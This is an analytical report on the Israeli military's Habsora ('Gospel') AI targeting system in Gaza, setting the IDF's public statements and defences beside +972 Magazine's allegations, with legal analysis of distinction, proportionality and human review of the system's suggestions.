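# The Israeli military's defense of its Habsora ("Gospel") targeting system

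## What the IDF said about Habsora before November 2023

Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", is software that combines intelligence from many sources and proposes objects in Gaza, such as buildings, as possible targets for the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) to strike. On 30 November 2023, almost eight weeks into the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October, the Israeli publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call reported from anonymous intelligence sources that Habsora could generate targets almost automatically. A former intelligence officer told them that it amounted to a "mass assassination factory". *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, an IDF web page last updated in October 2026, describes Habsora as an aid to human analysts and calls the claim that it selects targets autonomously "completely false" (IDF, 2024). The two sides disagree about what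 the software does, how carefully people check its suggestions, and whether the resulting strikes are lawful. For more than four years before this dispute began, Israeli officers had talked freely about their targeting technology, mostly about its speed.

### Targets, target banks and the law

In this report, a target is an object or person that the IDF has identified as one it may strike. A commander still has to decide whether to attack it. The target bank is the IDF's list of identified targets. The Jerusalem Post (2023), which visited the bank's headquarters that spring, reported that the entries made in peacetime are usually command centres, lookout posts and places where Hamas or the Lebanese group Hezbollah makes or stores weapons. Entries become outdated, so staff are supposed to check again shortly before a strike that the military object is still there and that no civilians have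 moved into the line of fire.

The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2024), examined six Israeli attacks in Gaza and raised concerns under three rules of the law of war. The IDF says it assesses attacks against the same three rules before carrying them out.

- **Distinction** requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object counts as a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, so a block of flats can become one through what people do inside it.
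- **Proportionality** forbids a strike whose expected harm to civilians and civilian objects (the collateral damage) is excessive relative to the military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- **Precautions** are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and to spare civilians, for example through the choice of weapon or a warning.

Habsora bears most directly on distinction, because its suggestions indicate that an object may be military. Proportionality also depends on the target's importance, the weapon the attacker chooses, and who is in the building on the day of the strike.

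### A directorate to keep the bank full

Before 2019, the IDF ran short of targets when it fought in Gaza. The Jerusalem Post reported that the military entered each round of fighting with a bank of targets it had built in peacetime and struck the best ones in the first days. Meanwhile, Hamas and Islamic Jihad, the second-largest armed group in Gaza, moved people and weapons out of the places the IDF knew about. The IDF could locate rocket crews when they fired, but it needed fresh intelligence to find new command centres and hiding places, and that intelligence came too slowly.

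Aviv Kochavi made target acquisition a priority when he became chief of staff in 2019, and ordered the creation of the Targets Directorate within military intelligence. Israel National News reported the opening of the directorate's centre at the Glilot base. The directorate was to bring together all the units that acquire targets and raise the rate of acquisition "for all sectors", starting with Gaza. It would also apply military intelligence's data science and machine learning to target acquisition for the first time. Tamir Hayman, then head of military intelligence, said at the time that "along with the quantity, our job is to not disappoint in quality".

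Much of the change was organisational. Before 2019, according to The Jerusalem Post, the people who built the target bank worked in many different places, withheld information from one another, and passed targets to the air force over a special telephone line to someone who wrote them down by hand. By 2023 the IDF had put 200 trained targeting soldiers in one location. Their average age was 24 or 25, and they had completed a three-month course. Any comparison of output before and after 2019 therefore measures the combined effect of the reorganisation and the AI.

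### The "first AI war"

The directorate's first large test was Operation Guardian of the Walls, eleven days of fighting against Hamas and Islamic Jihad in May 2021. The IDF called it the first AI war. A senior intelligence officer told the Jerusalem Post, in an article reposted by War Defence News (2021), that no earlier IDF campaign had relied on AI as "a key component and power multiplier". According to excerpts on the technology site Slashdot, soldiers of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, created several new programs, including "Alchemist" and "Gospel". *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, found that Habsora had won an innovation award in 2020, but the IDF says it first used the system in an operation in 2021.

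JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), written by a group of retired American officers, gives the fullest early description of the method. JINSA, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, and its report is admiring. According to the report, the IDF spent several years gathering billions of pieces of intelligence from drones, aircraft, seismic monitors along the border and other sensors. Machine learning picked out patterns typical of likely targets, such as rocket launchers or command infrastructure. Analysts working with the software in "man-machine teams" then reviewed the candidates and built target folders before the fighting. Once the fighting began, aircraft, drones and tanks sent new data on launches and movements, and the IDF quickly repeated the process. In the second half of the operation,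 it produced several hundred new targets in days, which JINSA says could once have taken a year.

Near the end of the operation, *IDF: Most main targets in Gaza have been hit* (Zitun, 2021) reported intelligence officials as saying that the IDF had nonetheless almost depleted its Gaza target bank. It could now refill the bank during the fighting by using AI, cross-referencing sources and analysing anomalies. A senior officer quoted by Daily Alert said that a new centre produced hundreds of targets, "allowing the military to continue to fight as long as it needs to".

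Officers also presented the technology as a way to spare civilians. Their main example was the killing of Bassem Issa, the commander of Hamas's Gaza City brigade, in a tunnel under a high-rise surrounded by six schools and a clinic. The Jerusalem Post article reported no civilian deaths in that strike. JINSA argued more generally that better intelligence let the IDF hit a particular floor of a building and finish the campaign sooner, with less damage overall.

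The JINSA report also contains the most informative technical criticism from this period, which carries some weight because JINSA was so sympathetic to the IDF. The IDF had many examples of targets but had not kept records of the cases that analysts examined and rejected. A classifier learns to tell two categories apart from examples of both. Without the rejected cases, the software had little to learn from about the objects that matter most for distinction, those that look military but are not. Blaise Misztal, JINSA's vice president for policy, told Brumfiel two years later that "hopefully" the IDF had since fixed this.

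It is unclear how many of the targets in the 2021 campaign came from Habsora. The IDF said it struck about 1,500 targets, and Brumfiel attributes roughly 200 of them to Habsora. *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), written by legal scholars for West Point's Lieber Institute, connects the figure of 200 with a tool that Unit 8200 used to identify the leaders of Hamas missile units and anti-tank operatives. The IDF, however, describes Habsora as a system for finding objects rather than people. One of the two attributions may be wrong, or the press may have grouped several programs under the best-known name.

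### Fifty a year, a hundred a day

The most quoted number about Habsora, 100 new targets a day, comes from an interview in which Kochavi, the former IDF chief, never mentioned the system. Ynetnews published the interview, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, on 30 June 2023, a few months after he left office. Kochavi was describing the Targets Directorate, a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers "powered by AI capabilities", which he called "a machine". He said that once the IDF activated this machine in Guardian of the Walls, it generated 100 new targets every day, and the IDF attacked half of them. In the past, he said, the IDF had produced 50 targets in Gaza in a year.

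The hundred targets a day were the wartime output of a large staff using several software tools during one short operation in May 2021. The fifty a year is an older figure for Gaza alone, from an unspecified period. Business Insider's *Israel lets AI help it figure out where to bomb* (2023) used the two figures to calculate an increase of more than 70,000 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but the figures are hard to compare. Other IDF figures from the same months imply much smaller gains. One is from a November 2022 speech by Kochavi, which JNS reported in *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month as it did in a year'*.

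| Source | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi's speech, November 2022 (JNS) | a year's targets | the same number in "a month or two", depending on the arena | 6 to 12 times |
| Briefing at the target bank, spring 2023 (The Jerusalem Post) | 10 targets in 10 days | about 100 in 10 days | 10 times |
| Kochavi's interview, June 2023 (Ynetnews) | 50 a year in Gaza | 100 a day in May 2021 | about 730 times |

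The estimates probably differ because the two lower ones describe routine work, while the interview compares a peacetime year with days of open war, when launch sites and moving fighters are easier to detect. A tenfold rise is probably a better measure of what the reorganisation and the software achieved together in ordinary conditions.

Kochavi's remark that the IDF attacked half the targets also does not show how accurate the targets were, because he did not explain why the IDF did not attack the other half. Analysts or commanders may have rejected those targets as mistaken or too dangerous to civilians, or given them low priority, or the operation may have ended first.

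According to the Jerusalem Post's briefing, greater capacity also meant that the directorate could pursue people and sites that had not been worth the effort before, a change that the totals do not show. The Post gave the example of a lower-level fighter whom the IDF knows only to be near a small, partly hidden "green and orange wall". This affects proportionality, because a target of less military value can justify less harm to nearby civilians. The Post noted that the change could lead to more errors or lower standards, and reported that the IDF believed its standards were higher than ever.

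### The statement of 2 November 2023

The IDF publicly named Habsora as part of the current war on 2 November 2023, in a short post on its website. Among English-language outlets that have quoted the post in translation, DefenseMirror has the longest extract, in *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"* (2023). According to the post, Habsora allows the use of automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace" by rapidly and automatically extracting updated intelligence. It then gives a recommendation to the "researcher", the IDF's word here for the intelligence analyst. The IDF wrote that the goal was "a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification performed by a person".

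That last phrase can be read in at least two ways. It could describe a goal for the software, that it should learn to pick the targets a competent analyst would pick. It could also describe a safeguard, in which a target goes forward only if an analyst has independently identified it too. Under the first reading, if the analyst sees the recommendation first, a high rate of agreement may mean that the software is good, or only that the analyst tends to go along with it. Translation adds to the uncertainty, since Business Insider, working from its own translation, paraphrased the aim as an attempt to match and even exceed what a human might suggest.

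The rest of the post covered how targets reach the forces. According to Brumfiel's summary, the analyst decides whether to pass on a recommendation, and the directorate can then send the target to the air force, the navy, or directly to ground commanders through an app called "Pillar of Fire" on their military phones. A senior officer spoke of making intelligence fully accessible down to brigade level, insisted that "we do not compromise the quality of the intelligence" and promised "minimal harm to those not involved". Business Insider gave the directorate's informal name as the "target factory", so the factory image was already in use four weeks before +972's source used it.

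### Twelve thousand targets

In the same days the IDF announced a total of more than 12,000 targets, and news outlets have disagreed ever since about what it counted. The headline of Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* says 12,000 targets were "identified", while its text says they were struck. The Times of Israel reported that the IDF had struck more than 12,000 targets since 7 October and had identified some 1,200 new ones since the ground offensive began the week before. The IDF's *Daily Recap* (2023) for 8 November supports that reading, since it continues the same running count with over 14,000 targets struck. The 12,000 figure counts targets struck by all branches of the military combined, and the IDF did not say how many of them began as suggestions from Habsora.

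Ynetnews also reported that the directorate had entered the war with several thousand identified targets in Gaza, had since tripled the list, and was adding about 150 a day. That rate fits reasonably well with 1,200 in roughly a week, but badly with a senior intelligence official's statement to The Jerusalem Post, in *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023), that the IDF was generating and striking 90 percent of the targets in real time. Ninety percent of 11,000 strikes over 26 days would be about 380 new targets a day. The official may have meant only some of the strikes, or counted updated targets as new, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

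### What the IDF did not publish

Despite the numbers, the IDF released very little that would let an outsider judge the system. JINSA's list of sensors shows what intelligence the military collected in 2021, but the IDF did not specify which of it Habsora uses, or how much weight the software gives to an intercepted call compared with a satellite image, for example. It also gave no error rate, such as the share of suggestions that analysts rejected or the share of struck targets later found to be civilian.

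The IDF also did not say how long analysts spend on a suggestion. The Jerusalem Post reported that the IDF could now "incriminate" a new target in three minutes, down from 24 hours. In context, this is the time it takes to connect scattered pieces of intelligence. It does not show how long a person then spends deciding whether the connection is right, which one would need to know to judge the value of the analyst's check at 100 or 150 targets a day. Business Insider asked the IDF what human checks the targeting program had, how the system determined who was a Hamas militant, and how many civilians had died because of its assessments, and received no immediate reply.

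## What +972 reported and the case against the system

*‘A mass assassination factory’*, by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, came out in +972 Magazine in November 2023, the day before a short truce in Gaza broke down. It offers three explanations for the number of people Israel's bombing had killed: the IDF had widened its permission to strike buildings that were not distinctly military, had loosened its limits on expected civilian deaths, and was using Habsora, which could "generate" targets almost automatically. The first two were decisions by commanders and could have caused a very high death toll however the IDF found its targets.

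### The seven sources

Abraham interviewed seven anonymous current and former members of Israeli intelligence, including military intelligence and air force personnel who had taken part in operations in Gaza. He also used testimony from Palestinians, data and documents from Gaza, and statements by the IDF Spokesperson and other Israeli institutions.

The seven sources differed in what they knew. Three had helped plan or carry out strikes on high-rises in earlier wars. Five confirmed that intelligence files record how many civilians a strike on a home may kill. One had worked in the Targets Directorate. Abraham does not say how many of them had used Habsora, or when, so his article does not establish that all seven had firsthand knowledge of the software.

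The report also has gaps that its author acknowledges. +972 Magazine had no data on how many fighters the strikes on private homes had killed or wounded, and the IDF did not answer its questions about specific attacks. The report also does not give the number of struck targets that came from Habsora. Two weeks later, Brumfiel wrote that NPR had not independently verified the claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary by Noah Sylvia for the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the IDF opens its systems.

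### What the "factory" was

The phrase "mass assassination factory" comes from one former intelligence officer, who used it to describe how Habsora enables the army's large-scale bombing of homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad live. The officer said the "emphasis is on quantity and not on quality".

The same officer said that a human eye "will go over the targets before each attack" but "need not spend a lot of time on them". So this officer, who supplied the headline, was complaining about a shallow review and did not claim that the software acts alone. "Almost automatically" is the magazine's own wording. The closest testimony is from the source who had worked in the Targets Directorate: "We prepare the targets automatically and work according to a checklist." This source said there was no time to look into a target in depth, and that "we are judged according to how many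 targets we manage to generate". This is one person's account of the unit, but if it is right, analysts had a reason to accept doubtful suggestions even when they had time to question them.

According to the sources, most senior Hamas officials go into the tunnels when a war starts, so the members the IDF can find above ground are relatively junior. Habsora's recommended targets included their houses. A house is an object, which fits the IDF's description of Habsora, but in these cases the IDF bombs it because of a person who lives there. The sources said no military activity took place in most of these homes. A fighter can be a lawful target at home, but the family and neighbours are still civilians, so their protection depends mostly on the proportionality rule.

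Abraham's case that Habsora increased the scale of the bombing relies mainly on published totals.

| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead, 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | about 155 |
| Pillar of Defense, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | about 190 |
| Protective Edge, 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | about 103 to 122 |
| Guardian of the Walls, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | about 136 |
| Gaza war, to 10 November 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | about 430 |

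Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had run out of targets of military value after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. In 2023 the rate was two to four times higher, and the IDF still had targets after almost two months. Abraham wrote that the explanation "may lie" in Habsora.

This is an inference, and there are other explanations. Ground troops reveal new targets as they advance, and the 2023 total appears to include strikes by every branch of the military. The IDF may also have changed what it treated as a target. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members, so a decision to bomb the homes of the most junior ones would have made the list much longer. The software would then have made it practical to find those homes. The published totals do not separate the effect of such a decision from the effect of the software.

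### Looser limits on civilian deaths

According to Abraham's sources, each target file includes the expected collateral damage, and commanders set a general limit. One source said that under the directive "Collateral Damage 5", the army could strike any target if the strike was expected to kill five or fewer civilians. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that in the past, a house marked at that level got approval only if a senior Hamas commander was known to live there. Another source said the number of civilian deaths permitted in an attack on a senior official had risen from dozens to hundreds.

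All of this is testimony about rules that the IDF had not published. But Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, told reporters on the record that "where there is an enemy", the IDF no longer used "roof knocking", a small first strike that warns residents to leave.

RUSI compares these fixed numbers to the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" that American forces used in Iraq and Afghanistan. Such a number can work as a ceiling above which a more senior officer must decide. Treating it as general permission for any attack below the ceiling fits the law badly, because five civilian deaths might be lawful in an attack on a brigade commander but unlawful in an attack on a clerk.

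A general permission would also make Habsora's speed matter much more. If commanders may strike any target whose expected civilian deaths fall below a certain number, then twice as many target files means roughly twice as many permitted strikes, and nobody has to decide again how much harm is acceptable.

### Power targets

The sources divided the IDF's targets in Gaza into roughly four classes. Tactical targets are ordinary military targets, such as rocket launchers, weapons stores and armed cells. Underground targets are mostly tunnels, some of them beneath homes. The third class is operatives' homes, discussed above. Power targets (*matarot otzem* in Hebrew) are high-rises and residential towers in city centers, and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices.

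According to statements by the IDF's own spokesperson on 11 October 2023, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days, or 49 percent, were power targets. The IDF had struck nine such targets during the whole of the 2021 operation.

Three sources said that these strikes were meant to put "civil pressure" on Hamas by hurting Palestinian society. One who had taken part in earlier offensives said that the army asked for "high-rise buildings with half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas", and saw that floor as "an excuse that allows the army to cause a lot of destruction". Some on-the-record statements are consistent with this account. After the IDF bombed four tall buildings at the end of the 2014 war, the Israeli security establishment explained that it wanted to show Gazans that "nothing is immune anymore". In 2018 an air force officer said that attacking power targets had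 "a very significant effect on the other side", and stressed that the IDF had evacuated the buildings and killed no one.

That last condition seems to have weakened in 2023. Sources who had compiled power targets said they used to assume zero civilian deaths because the military evacuated towers first, which took two to three hours of phone calls, warning missiles and drone checks. +972 Magazine found at least two residential high-rises that the IDF brought down without warning in October 2023. One was the 12-storey Al-Taj building in Gaza City, where residents said the strike buried about 120 people. The magazine assumed that these buildings were power targets but could not confirm it.

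Abraham does not report that Habsora chose the power targets. His sources on how those targets were chosen describe people looking for suitable towers in earlier wars, and his passages on Habsora concern private homes. Habsora could well have suggested some of the high-rises, since Human Rights Watch (2024) describes it as generating lists of buildings and other structures to attack. But the IDF entered the war with several thousand targets already in its bank, more than it struck in those five days, so it may not have needed many new ones. The figure of 1,329 is therefore good evidence about the IDF's policy but weak evidence about Habsora.

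### One office in a tower

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, an object is a military objective only if it contributes to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Israel has not joined the Protocol, but the test is also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty too.

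A single Hamas office on the tenth floor of a residential tower would pass both parts of the test if it were a command post. The source who spoke of "half a floor" gave less clear examples: a spokesperson's office and a place where operatives meet. A spokesperson's work does not by itself contribute to military action, and a meeting place qualifies only if the meetings contribute to it.

The advantage also has to be military. On the usual reading of the law, pressure on civilians to turn against Hamas does not count as a military advantage, and the Protocol separately forbids attacks whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. An attacker who gains a real military advantage does not break the law merely by welcoming the effect on morale. The difficulty arises when the attacker would not have carried out the strike for the military advantage alone, as the sources describe.

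Lawyers disagree about whether a command post on one floor makes the whole tower a military objective. On either view, the residents remain civilians, and the attacker must take feasible precautions, such as using a smaller weapon if one would suffice. A security source said that in the 2021 strikes the army could have hit the Hamas sites inside the towers with more accurate weapons. Another source said that the military value of a power target usually did not justify bringing down even an empty building.

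The IDF told +972 Magazine that it attacks military targets, not civilians, and that Hamas "places its operatives and military assets in the heart of the civilian population", including in hospitals, mosques and schools. Tishler said all the early attacks had a legitimate military target, but that the air force had struck entire neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". Abraham's sources agreed that Hamas deliberately endangers civilians.

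The IDF's answer is a good reply to the claim that the towers contained nothing military, but it does not show that the military advantage was large enough to justify the strikes, or that a smaller strike would not have worked. A former intelligence official accepted the IDF's premise but concluded that, because there is something of Hamas in every building, the army can turn any high-rise into a target if it wants to. The same would be true of software that searches for connections to Hamas. Where Hamas governed and had tens of thousands of members, a connection may be easy to find and only weak evidence of a building's military importance.

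### Why speed is not accuracy

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who studies military technology, argues that claims about precision confuse whether a weapon hits what the attacker aimed at with whether the attacker was right to identify it as a target. A guided bomb can land exactly where it was aimed and still hit the wrong flat. Suchman points out in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025) that no improvement in the weapon can correct a mistaken identification.

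She applies the same reasoning to machine learning. Developers train and test a classifier against "ground truth", examples that people have already labelled, so the classifier reproduces the assumptions behind the labels. If analysts have been too ready to label a building as military because a Hamas member visited it, software trained on their labels will make the same mistake faster, and will score well on any test that uses those labels. Habsora and the analysts could therefore reach the "complete match" that the IDF wants while both are wrong.

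Speed may also weaken the human check. Suchman told Brumfiel that reviewers have less room for real judgment as the pace rises. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, said that analysts under pressure will be more likely to accept the machine's recommendations whether or not they are correct, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

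Even a real gain in accuracy might not reduce the number of mistakes if the system also produces more targets. To use invented figures, if 10 percent of 100 targets are wrong, there are 10 wrong targets, but if 5 percent of 1,000 targets are wrong, there are 50.

None of this proves that Habsora is less accurate than analysts working without it. RUSI notes that a reliable system could reduce unintended deaths because it can take in far more intelligence than a person. But Sylvia thinks the IDF used its systems mainly to expand and speed up targeting. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Suchman observes that militaries do not publish the details needed to judge whether such systems are valid.

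Suchman's argument is less convincing where she reasons from the destruction itself. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, she writes that the bombardment of Gaza shifted the case for AI targeting from accuracy to speed, and quotes the IDF spokesperson Daniel Hagari, who said early in the war that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". But Hagari was talking about the bombing in general, and the IDF was still claiming both speed and "minimal harm" for Habsora some weeks later. The destruction would also be widespread if the IDF identified its targets correctly and accepted a great deal of harm around them. One of Abraham's sources described the bombing this way, saying "Everything is intentional." If that is right, better identification would have saved few of the people who died.

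### Each strike on its own terms

Ben Daniel (2026) builds on this possibility in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, which +972 published exactly three years after Abraham's report. The essay opens with an exchange that the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth had described. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, told ministers that 1,500 targets had been struck. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi replied that the IDF had not approved that many. Netanyahu said that he did not care about targets and told him to "bring down buildings".

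According to Ben Daniel, the government wanted more destruction than the army's procedures could supply. The procedures required a target for each strike, and AI helped meet the demand by producing thousands of targets. Officers approved each strike separately and counted the civilians it killed as collateral damage. Attacks are also judged one at a time under the law of war, so a campaign of mass bombardment could look like thousands of separate, defensible decisions. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* quotes Abraham making a similar point, that AI let Israel achieve "the effective results of carpet bombing" while keeping the legitimacy of an assault based on data.

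This is harder for the IDF to answer than a charge of inaccuracy because it does not depend on any strike being a mistake. Ori Schwarz, who studied Israeli intelligence's use of AI in the war, reaches the same conclusion. Schwarz argues that the military wanted to maximise killing but needed a separate justification for each target because lawyers were part of the approval process. In Schwarz's account, officers supplied these justifications by using different data to build a different story each time, which could happen even if the system never made an error. Legal review would then be part of the problem. Ben Daniel holds that the lawyers' approval came to legitimise the attacks instead of restraining them, according to Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), a Turkish summary of the essay.

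The evidence for the argument is uneven. The cabinet exchange is a second-hand account. The IDF itself reported striking 15,000 targets by 10 November, and UN satellite analysis found that about 78 percent of Gaza's structures were damaged or destroyed by July 2025. Ben Daniel infers from those facts that Israel could not have done this without AI. The essay also treats the IDF's AI systems together. It gives most weight to the killing of junior operatives with their families, which involves Lavender, a separate database about people, at least as much as Habsora.

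The software's effect on the destruction depends largely on whether the procedures restrained the army. If Netanyahu could have had the buildings bombed without approved targets, the software was a convenience and the destruction would have happened anyway. Halevi's answer suggests that the army felt bound to have a target for each strike. If so, a tool that supplied targets faster removed a practical limit on the bombing.

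Ben Daniel is right that proportionality applies to each attack separately, but other parts of international law apply to a campaign as a whole. In South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, where hearings opened in January 2024, the judges have to consider Israel's intent and overall conduct, so a file for every strike would not be a complete defence. The files would still have helped army officers decide on each strike at the time, years before any court could rule on the campaign.

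## How the IDF defends the system

The IDF's reply to +972's report of November 2023 defended the bombing rather than the software. Two weeks later the military was still promoting its use of AI. Brumfiel reported that, according to the military, AI was selecting many of its targets in real time, and Habsora had sped up the search while reducing civilian casualties. By then, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets. "Selecting" was Brumfiel's word and may not have been the IDF's, but the IDF has since denied that AI selects targets. From 2024 on, the IDF mostly stopped praising the system's speed in its statements and presented Habsora as an aid at the start of a long human process.

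### "Simply a database"

The IDF's first detailed reply was about Lavender, a separate database about people. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* (2026) summarises the allegations Abraham published in April 2024, in which six intelligence sources said that officers had relied heavily on Lavender's output early in the war, sometimes with little human review. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database". It said the database is used to cross-reference intelligence about members of armed groups and is not a list of people the IDF may attack. The IDF also said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.

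Parts of the IDF's reply also apply to buildings. The IDF said that analysts must examine each proposed target independently and that it assesses expected civilian harm for each strike. It also argued that, legally, commanders judge proportionality on the information they have before a strike, so a terrible result does not by itself prove that they judged wrongly.

The denial about prediction, however, covers only people. The IDF could hardly make the same denial about Habsora, because in a statement issued two months later it described the software as picking out objects that are more likely than others to be military.

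### The statement of June 2024

The IDF published its fullest defence on 18 June 2024, in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*. It last updated the page on 19 October 2026, so some of the current wording may be newer than the original.

The IDF says it is "completely false" that Habsora and Lavender use AI to select strike targets autonomously, or that it uses them to strike targets in breach of international law. The first denial does not address the complaint of +972's main source, who had said that human checks were shallow rather than that a machine acted alone.

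According to the statement, Habsora combines large amounts of data from separate datasets and suggests that an analyst look into physical objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation with a terror group". The IDF says it needs this help because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides its military assets among civilians, which leaves analysts with more material than they can combine by hand. It says the tools use intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised, and that analysts could reach the same results without them.

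The IDF also lists the kinds of intelligence it uses to identify targets, including satellite images, intercepted communications, human sources, enemy documents and open sources. The list covers target identification in general, and the IDF does not specify which of these Habsora uses.

"Affiliation" is looser than the legal test. A flat where a Hamas member lives has some affiliation with Hamas, but the analyst still has to establish that it is a military objective.

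### From suggestion to target

A standard operating procedure that binds all IDF intelligence officers governs this step. The IDF describes the procedure but does not reproduce it. A trained and authorised analyst must always make the identification. The analyst examines the basis and validity of Habsora's suggestion and decides whether the object meets the definition of a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. A suggestion from Habsora can never be the sole basis for a target, however accurate the tool is.

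The IDF calls the analyst's examination independent, but the analyst carries it out "in light of the sources the suggestion is based on", and adds other sources where they are relevant. The analyst therefore makes a separate judgment, but possibly from the same evidence the software used. If an old intercept wrongly connects a flat with Hamas, the software will use it and the analyst may then read the same intercept and agree, though a good analyst might notice that it was old. The IDF's statement does not set a minimum amount of further evidence or a minimum time for the examination.

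The definition of a military objective that the IDF quotes from the procedure also contains only half of the legal test. It requires that the object contribute to military action, but not that attacking it offer a definite military advantage. This may only be an abbreviation, or the IDF may leave the question of advantage to the people who plan the strike. If it does, an analyst could correctly identify a tower with one Hamas office as a target, and the IDF would rely on the planners to decide whether there was any good military reason to attack it.

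### From target to strike

An operational commander, not the intelligence officers who identify a target, decides whether to strike it. Other professionals assess the plan, and the commander considers operational, policy, humanitarian and legal matters before deciding. For each attack, IDF procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. They do not permit approval by category, which would rule out, for example, a general permission to bomb the home of every junior operative.

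The statement is unclear about when the proportionality assessment happens. One passage lists it among the steps taken after a target "is approved for strike", but the questions and answers at the end of the page place it before an attack is approved. Both could be correct if the first passage means approval of the target and the second means approval of a particular strike on it. The order matters because a commander who approves a strike before seeing the civilian estimate cannot have weighed it in that decision.

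### The claim that the tools reduce harm

Besides defending Habsora as harmless, the IDF argues that it improves analysis because analysts see more of the relevant intelligence, and more recent intelligence, and so make fewer mistakes. It concludes that such technology helps the military achieve its aims while reducing unintended harm to civilians. The IDF later told the Washington Post, in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, that "if anything" the tools had "minimised collateral damage".

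The reasoning is plausible for harm caused by misidentified targets. An analyst who sees a recent report that Hamas has left a building is less likely to propose the building as a target. The IDF gives no figures to show how often this happens, such as error rates with and without the software. Better identification also does little to protect the family of a correctly identified fighter.

### *NAZA*

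The dispute returned to the news on 10 September 2026, when *NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, opened at the Venice Film Festival. It won the festival's Special Jury Prize. The title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’* (2026), an essay +972 Magazine published the day the film opened, the directors write that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, at night on the rooftops of Tel Aviv. Most were intelligence officers. The soldiers feared retaliation, so the directors kept them anonymous.

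The film's argument concerns the whole targeting system, of which the AI tools are one part. The directors conclude that the army killed civilians intentionally, and that the fighter it was supposedly after was often incidental and in many cases not in the house. One officer describes hundreds of cases in which he listened to a family going about its life and then cleared the bombing. The directors had already published some of the testimony in +972, Local Call and the Guardian, so the film is not wholly independent confirmation of those reports.

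The IDF rejected the allegations on 11 September. It said that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served in the IDF, and that they spoke about strategy far above the level of junior soldiers. It objected to their use of legal terms, especially "genocide". On AI, it said only that people alone select and approve strikes. The IDF also reminded soldiers, including those in the film, that military orders require them to report violations of the law. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026), Prime Minister Netanyahu has called for an investigation into the film's participants, which makes the witnesses' wish for anonymity easier to understand.

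A few days later, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* (2026) gave the military's view, reporting that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions and that the air force sometimes redirected missiles already in flight when civilians appeared near the strike zone. The IDF also acknowledged to the Post that people make more mistakes when they have less time to understand the battlefield. Its example was the rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024, when a vehicle got stuck and the IDF had minutes to save the rescuers. The critics make the same point about analysts who must work fast, although desk work is very different from such an emergency.

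### Seven stages

A military official gave the most detailed account of the procedure to Ariel Oseran (2026) of the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS on 24 September.

| Stage | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence analysis | Analysts | Gather and cross-reference intelligence |
| 2. Intelligence verification | A separate intelligence officer | Verifies the material and decides whether to designate the target |
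| 3. Operational planning | Staff from outside intelligence | Choose the munitions, timing and desired effect |
| 4. Legal review | Military legal advisers | Assess legality, set conditions or return the plan |
| 5. Command decision | Operational commanders | Weigh civilian harm against military advantage, then approve, restrict or reject the strike |
| 6. Real-time assessment | Not specified | Check the latest surveillance or intelligence, which can change or cancel the strike |
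| 7. Post-strike review | A separate unit | Assesses the outcome and reports on it |

The official said all the film's witnesses had served in the first stage and could not know what happened afterwards. An analyst might see a high estimate of civilian deaths and assume the strike went ahead on that basis. In later stages, the military could have lowered the estimate by choosing another weapon, narrowing the target, waiting for a better time, or taking account of residents who had left after a warning.

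This is a good objection to some of the testimony, because someone who saw only a preliminary estimate cannot tell us how many deaths the commander expected. It is a much weaker objection to testimony about Habsora, which analysts use in the first stage. If the witnesses were first-stage analysts, they are best placed to describe how analysts treat its suggestions.

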